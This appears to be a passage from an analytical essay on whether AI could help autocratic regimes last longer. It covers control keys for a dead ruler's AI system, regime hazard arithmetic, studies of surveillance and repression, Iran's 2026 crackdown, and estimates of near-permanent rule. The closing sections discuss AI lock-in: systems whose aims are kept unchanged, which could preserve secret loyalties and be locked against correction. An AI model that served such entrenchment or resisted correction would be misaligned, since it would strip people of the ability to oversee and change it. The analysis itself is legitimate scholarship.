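The system obeys anyone with the right access, whatever the written rules. The founder might divide control among five guardians, each with a key, and set how many keys are needed to change the instructions. In the table, each guardian has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot and a separate 10 percent chance of having died, lost the key or refused to use it when a change is needed.

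| Keys required | Plotters have enough keys to take control | Too few keys for a necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The figures that make three of five look like a good compromise assume that the guardians act independently. Five people who share such power will know one another well, and a plotter among them needs to win over only two colleagues. The soldiers who guard the computers also have some control, since they can cut the power.

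The system has real authority over routine spending on the island because its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. The guardians and whoever words the questions decide what happens with the port. A small committee that speaks in the founder's name has replaced his personalist rule.

Such a committee might last, because each guardian may prefer to keep the founder's instructions rather than trust what the others would put in their place. The elites that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied rallied around a new leader to keep their privileges, and guardians could unite around a dead founder's recorded wishes in a similar way. The system would then hold the regime together mainly because the guardians found it useful, and they could drop it when they no longer did.

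### Trusts, wills and entrenched constitutions

People have long tried to control what happens after they die, and the law offers three well-tested ways to do it. A will distributes property once. A trust lets trustees manage property for others over many years. An entrenched constitution makes some rules unusually hard to change. Germany's, for example, bars any amendment abolishing the protection of human dignity.

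| | Who fills the gaps | Who can change it later | Why people comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | The executor and, in a dispute, a court | Usually only a court or the heirs acting together | Courts enforce it |
| Trust | The trustees and, in a dispute, a court | A court, or the trustees within limits | Courts can replace the trustees |
| Entrenched constitution | Usually a court | A large majority, or nobody without a new constitution | Courts, officials and voters expect one another to obey it |
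| Dead ruler's AI system | The system, or whoever questions it | Whoever holds the keys | It controls money, records or machines |

Trust law already deals with instructions that become outdated after their author's death. If a charity's purpose becomes impossible, courts in England and the United States can redirect its money to a similar one. Many legal systems also limit how long a private trust can last, because its founder knows too little about what people born a century later will need. An AI system carrying out a dead ruler's instructions could have similar safeguards. The instructions could expire after twenty years, and the system could refer any case they did not cover to a named body.

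Wills and trusts work because a court of living judges, which neither the dead man nor his heirs control, can settle what he meant and overrule an executor who cheats. In a centralised regime no one can overrule the ruler, so he has no such court to leave behind. Autocratic rulers have often overridden their constitutions. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count thirteen authoritarian leaders who got round their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them stayed for at least another decade or died in office.

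The founder could set up an independent court or council to restrain his successor. But if it were strong enough to do that, it would probably be strong enough to restrain him too, and he might not accept that. If it gained its powers only at his death, its members would have no practice in using them, and the new ruler would have good reason to dissolve it immediately.

### Longer lives

A ruler might prefer to avoid the question of succession by living longer, which Xi and Putin were overheard discussing near an open microphone in 2025. Medicine that kept him healthy would postpone the dangerous year after his death. It would also make an heir wait longer, which could be worse for the ruler than the illnesses of old age.

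In the earlier example, an heir with an even chance of winning a fight and moderate help from the law rebelled if he thought his chance of being dismissed was above 37.5 percent. If the ruler has a 3 percent chance of dismissing him in any year, the total risk is 26 percent for an heir who expects to wait ten years, so he stays loyal, but 70 percent for one who expects to wait forty, so he rebels. The ruler could wait until very late to name an heir, but he might then die in an accident before naming one. Good health also doesn't protect a ruler from protests, coups and civil wars, which already remove many rulers before old age does.

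## Whether the separate effects add up to a longer-lived regime

A regime has to survive every danger it faces, so protection against one may not make it last much longer. Whether a regime lasts longer with AI therefore depends on AI's combined effect on all these dangers.

### How hazards combine

If the causes of breakdown are independent, their hazards add up. With a constant total hazard *H*, a regime's chance of lasting *n* years is

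*e*^(−*Hn*).

This formula treats the risk as running continuously through the year. For small hazards it gives almost the same answer as (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The hazards in the table are invented and cover only events that end the regime.

| Yearly hazard | Without AI | AI halves three hazards | AI also adds shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Uprising | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
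| Policy disaster | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Succession | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shared failure | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| **Total** | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| **Regimes left after 50 years** | 8% | 22% | 14% |

Halving three of the hazards nearly triples the share of regimes that last 50 years. Adding a 1 percent annual hazard of shared failure, such as a fault in a model that every ministry relies on, removes more than half of that gain. These regimes are still better off with AI, and would be until that hazard reached 2 percent a year.

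The hazards that AI does not reduce limit how much it can prolong a regime. Even if AI removed the first three hazards completely and added no new ones, the 1 percent annual hazard from succession would still bring down about four regimes in ten within 50 years.

### When one hazard affects another

In practice the causes are not independent, because one mistake can raise several hazards at once. A ruler who believes a false harvest report may export grain during a shortage and provoke an uprising, which gives his generals a reason to remove him. An AI system that corrected such reports would lower the hazards of famine, uprising and coup together, but it would raise all three if somebody corrupted it.

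Preventing one kind of breakdown may also only delay a regime's fall. Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of a coup by insiders from 2 to 1 percent a year. If half of the regimes this saves soon fall to an uprising instead, because the grievances that would have led to a coup remain, the total risk drops by only half a percentage point.

Protection against one danger sometimes makes another worse. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general stays loyal partly because he would have to face the country's enemies himself after a coup. A ruler who used AI to eliminate those enemies would make a coup more tempting. Egorov and Sonin argue that better repression can lead a ruler to choose weaker advisers, which can make policy disasters more likely.

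A regime can have fewer small failures but face a greater risk of a large one. Suppose a regime faces ten local protests a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of growing into a revolution, so the yearly risk of revolution is about 1 percent. The police then use AI to prevent nine of the ten protests. If grievances build up and the remaining protest has a 2 percent chance of becoming a revolution, the yearly risk doubles even though protests fall by 90 percent.

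Anastasopoulos and Lian give two reasons to expect something like this. First, rulers who rely on rigid digital thresholds may get better at finding individual opponents but worse at sensing broad changes in society. Second, much of AI's deterrent effect comes from people's belief that it sees everything. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. If many people see the system fail at the same time, they may all lose their fear together. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure how often this happens.

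### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on AI and unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition.

Police buy more AI after unrest, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would be misleading. The study therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. Certain local weather conditions make unrest more likely on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers tested whether these conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

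Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought cameras, the effect fell by about half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. The result for AI alone narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level in the basic version of the test, but reaches it in some others.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run local governments. But police forces chose how much AI to buy, so another factor linked to those purchases could still explain part of the effect.

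The study cannot estimate the risk that the regime breaks down, because the same regime governed all these places throughout. A local police force can also call for help during a local protest, but not when the whole country is protesting. Yang and his co-authors say they do not take their findings to mean that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Their data also give some reason to doubt that suppressed protests always build up into larger ones. Unrest in one quarter of the year tended to be followed by more unrest in the next, so stopping a small protest may prevent others.

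Surveillance may also affect a regime more slowly, through the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argue that surveillance and censorship make people less likely to revolt but hold back innovation, because researchers need information and freedom to choose their own subjects. If growth slows as a result, the risk of the regime breaking down could rise years later. Karpa and his co-authors expect AI research to be a partial exception, because surveillance supplies it with data. *AI-tocracy* supports this with its finding that facial recognition firms had produced about 49 percent more software two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest.

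### Digital repression and survival across countries

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) studies regime survival directly, using expert ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and replacing social media with state-controlled versions. Governments can do some of this without AI, so the ratings are only a rough guide to AI's effects.

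In data collected by Frantz and her co-authors, 41 autocracies collapsed between 2001 and 2017, not counting those that fell to foreign invasion. This is a risk of collapse of about 3.7 percent a year. When they compared different regimes, those that scored one point higher on digital repression had an annual risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-point increase would raise a regime's chance of lasting 50 years from 16 to 30 percent.

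But the estimate is fragile, since it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. The researchers adjusted for income, online activity, the state's digital capacity and whether a party or an officer led the regime, but regimes that repress more online may still be stronger in ways the ratings do not measure.

They then compared each regime with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries. An increase in digital repression had almost no effect on the hazard of collapse. Digital repression could still help a ruler, because he may increase it when he is already in danger, which would hide any benefit. There were also few collapses. With 41 expected, chance alone could easily produce 35 or 47.

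The evidence on protest is clearer. In a typical year, 58 percent of these autocracies faced a protest, and a one-point rise in digital repression reduced that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points. Protests have also become a more common cause of breakdown. They ended 16 percent of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9 percent. A tool that works mainly against protesters is therefore more useful to a ruler now than it would have been in 1970.

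Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killing tended to increase when digital repression did. They suggest that better information about opponents lets a regime use violence more precisely, so it has less reason to give violence up.

Newer data could improve the survival estimates. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026) covers 2004 to 2024, which would add seven years to the period that Frantz and her co-authors studied, but those years still come before the first federal AI agents in the UAE. Researchers also still lack a full framework that links AI to how long autocracies last, according to Félix, Duarte and colleagues in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*.

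### Iran in January 2026

Iran is a test of the claim that surveillance can prevent an uprising. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces.

*Smrtonosni januar*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur relaying *New York Times* reporting, describes how protests over economic hardship in Iran began among bazaar traders and spread to poor and rural areas. The government first promised people small payments. When protesters called for the regime to fall, Ali Khamenei ordered his security council on 9 January to crush the protests by any means necessary. Security forces opened fire in at least 19 cities, and the protests were mostly over in less than four days.

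The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) dates the first shoot-to-kill orders to the evening before. Its witnesses described snipers and heavy machine guns, and said that the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a militia, did most of the killing.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because the government had shut down the internet. At the end of January, the Center reported 6,479 confirmed deaths and another 17,091 under review. In February, ABC News' *1 month after Iran regime’s deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts* cited an activist group's count of more than 6,400 dead and 51,500 arrested, which ABC News could not verify. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

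They conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, not technological control. The timing supports them, since the cameras had not kept people off the streets and the protests ended within days of the shooting. But the government had installed the cameras to enforce a dress code, not to predict a revolt, and nobody knows how large the protests would have been without any surveillance. Iran's experience shows that a regime with AI cameras can still face a mass uprising, though the cameras may still affect how often uprisings happen.

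The killing depended on armed men who obeyed. If they had refused, as Romania's soldiers eventually did in 1989, the cameras could hardly have saved the regime. A ruler in this position would probably gain more from machines that could replace those men than from better surveillance.

Khamenei defeated the uprising, but foreign enemies killed him seven weeks later. The regime outlived him, and in October Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described a new era of repression.

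### Estimates of near-permanent rule

Some researchers worry about regimes that last for millennia. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, considers totalitarian regimes, which demand the complete subservience of the whole population. Most centralised regimes demand less than that. The article gives a rough estimate for about the next century:

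- a 25 percent chance that technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench his power indefinitely;
- a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries;
- a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds.

The three numbers multiply to about 0.3 percent. The organisation says it is very unsure of all three. Halving each would give 0.04 percent, and doubling each would give 2.5 percent.

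The economist Bryan Caplan gave a higher estimate, but for a different event, in his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, as 80,000 Hours reports. His estimate depends mostly on whether countries remain independent. It drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one remains. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state.

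For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a total hazard below 0.07 percent a year (ln 2 ÷ 1,000). In the invented example, the hazard from succession alone is fourteen times that. To be 95 percent confident that a type of regime has a hazard this low, researchers would need to observe about 4,300 years of it without a breakdown, for example 43 regimes that each lasted a century.

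The record of ordinary autocracies cannot rule out a very durable regime of a new kind. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that a regime run by advanced AI would have a 4 percent risk of falling each year, and a 1 percent chance that its annual risk would be only 0.01 percent. The regime would then have about a 0.9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the low-risk case. A regime certain to face the average of the two risks, which is close to 4 percent, would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Estimates of the chance of near-permanent rule therefore depend on how likely it is that AI could bring the annual risk close to zero.

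### The argument for permanence

The case that AI could do this runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with much better AI than its rivals could defeat or intimidate them all.
2. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would let it stop resistance at home.
3. An AI system could pursue the ruler's aims after his death, so the regime would not need a human heir.
4. Engineers could keep that system's aims unchanged indefinitely.
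5. Nothing would then be left to bring the regime down.

Foreign enemies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, so a regime without rivals would avoid one common cause of failure. But a technological lead may not last, because other states can copy or steal the technology. A regime could also entrench itself in one large country without conquering the world, but it would still have rivals.

Iran shows that a regime can survive a severe foreign attack. In April 2026 its ambassador to Moscow said that US and Israeli attacks had failed to change the regime and had left the country more united, according to Iran International's *Ships can pass Hormuz safely, Iran ambassador to Russia says* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regime was still in power. To last a thousand years, however, a regime would have to survive every war it faced, which is much harder than surviving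 one.

Present evidence on resistance at home falls far short of showing that AI could keep a regime in power for a thousand years. If uprisings were the only threat and toppled regimes at a rate of 1 percent a year, AI would have to prevent about 93 percent of them to give a regime an even chance of lasting that long. In China, police AI reduced the effect of one trigger of local unrest by a quarter to a half. Defenders of the claim may be right that these systems date from before 2021 and that autonomous weapons would be far more effective, but new technology can also help a regime's opponents share information, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

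Handing over power would also need to become much safer. With a new ruler every 25 years, a regime would face about forty handovers in a thousand years. It would have an even chance of surviving them all only if the chance of collapse at each were no more than 1.7 percent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found a 6 percent chance of collapse after a ruler's natural death in dictatorships with strong institutions. At that rate, about 8 percent of regimes would survive forty handovers.

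An AI system that ruled in the dead leader's place would avoid these handovers, but only if its aims stayed the same.

The report *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the longest treatment of whether AI's aims could stay fixed. They argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals exactly and pursue them for an extremely long time. Computers can already store many copies of a file, compare them and correct any that have changed, whereas a human dynasty cannot copy its founder's character to his heirs in this way. An AI system could also move its code to new hardware before the old wore out.

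Exact copying protects the system against accidental change, but it would also preserve a misunderstood aim or a secret loyalty. Engineers could keep the power to correct such faults, but an enemy might then gain that power. Locking the system completely would mean that the regime had to face centuries of new circumstances with the judgement the system had at the start.

A sufficiently capable AI system could in principle adapt its methods while keeping its aims fixed, as a doctor adopts new drugs but still tries to cure people. It would have to apply those aims correctly in situations its makers never imagined, and nobody has tested an AI system for even a small fraction of the time a long-lived regime lasts.

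80,000 Hours adds that its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist any attempt at permanent rule. If governments took the low figure as a reason not to resist, the true risk would be higher.
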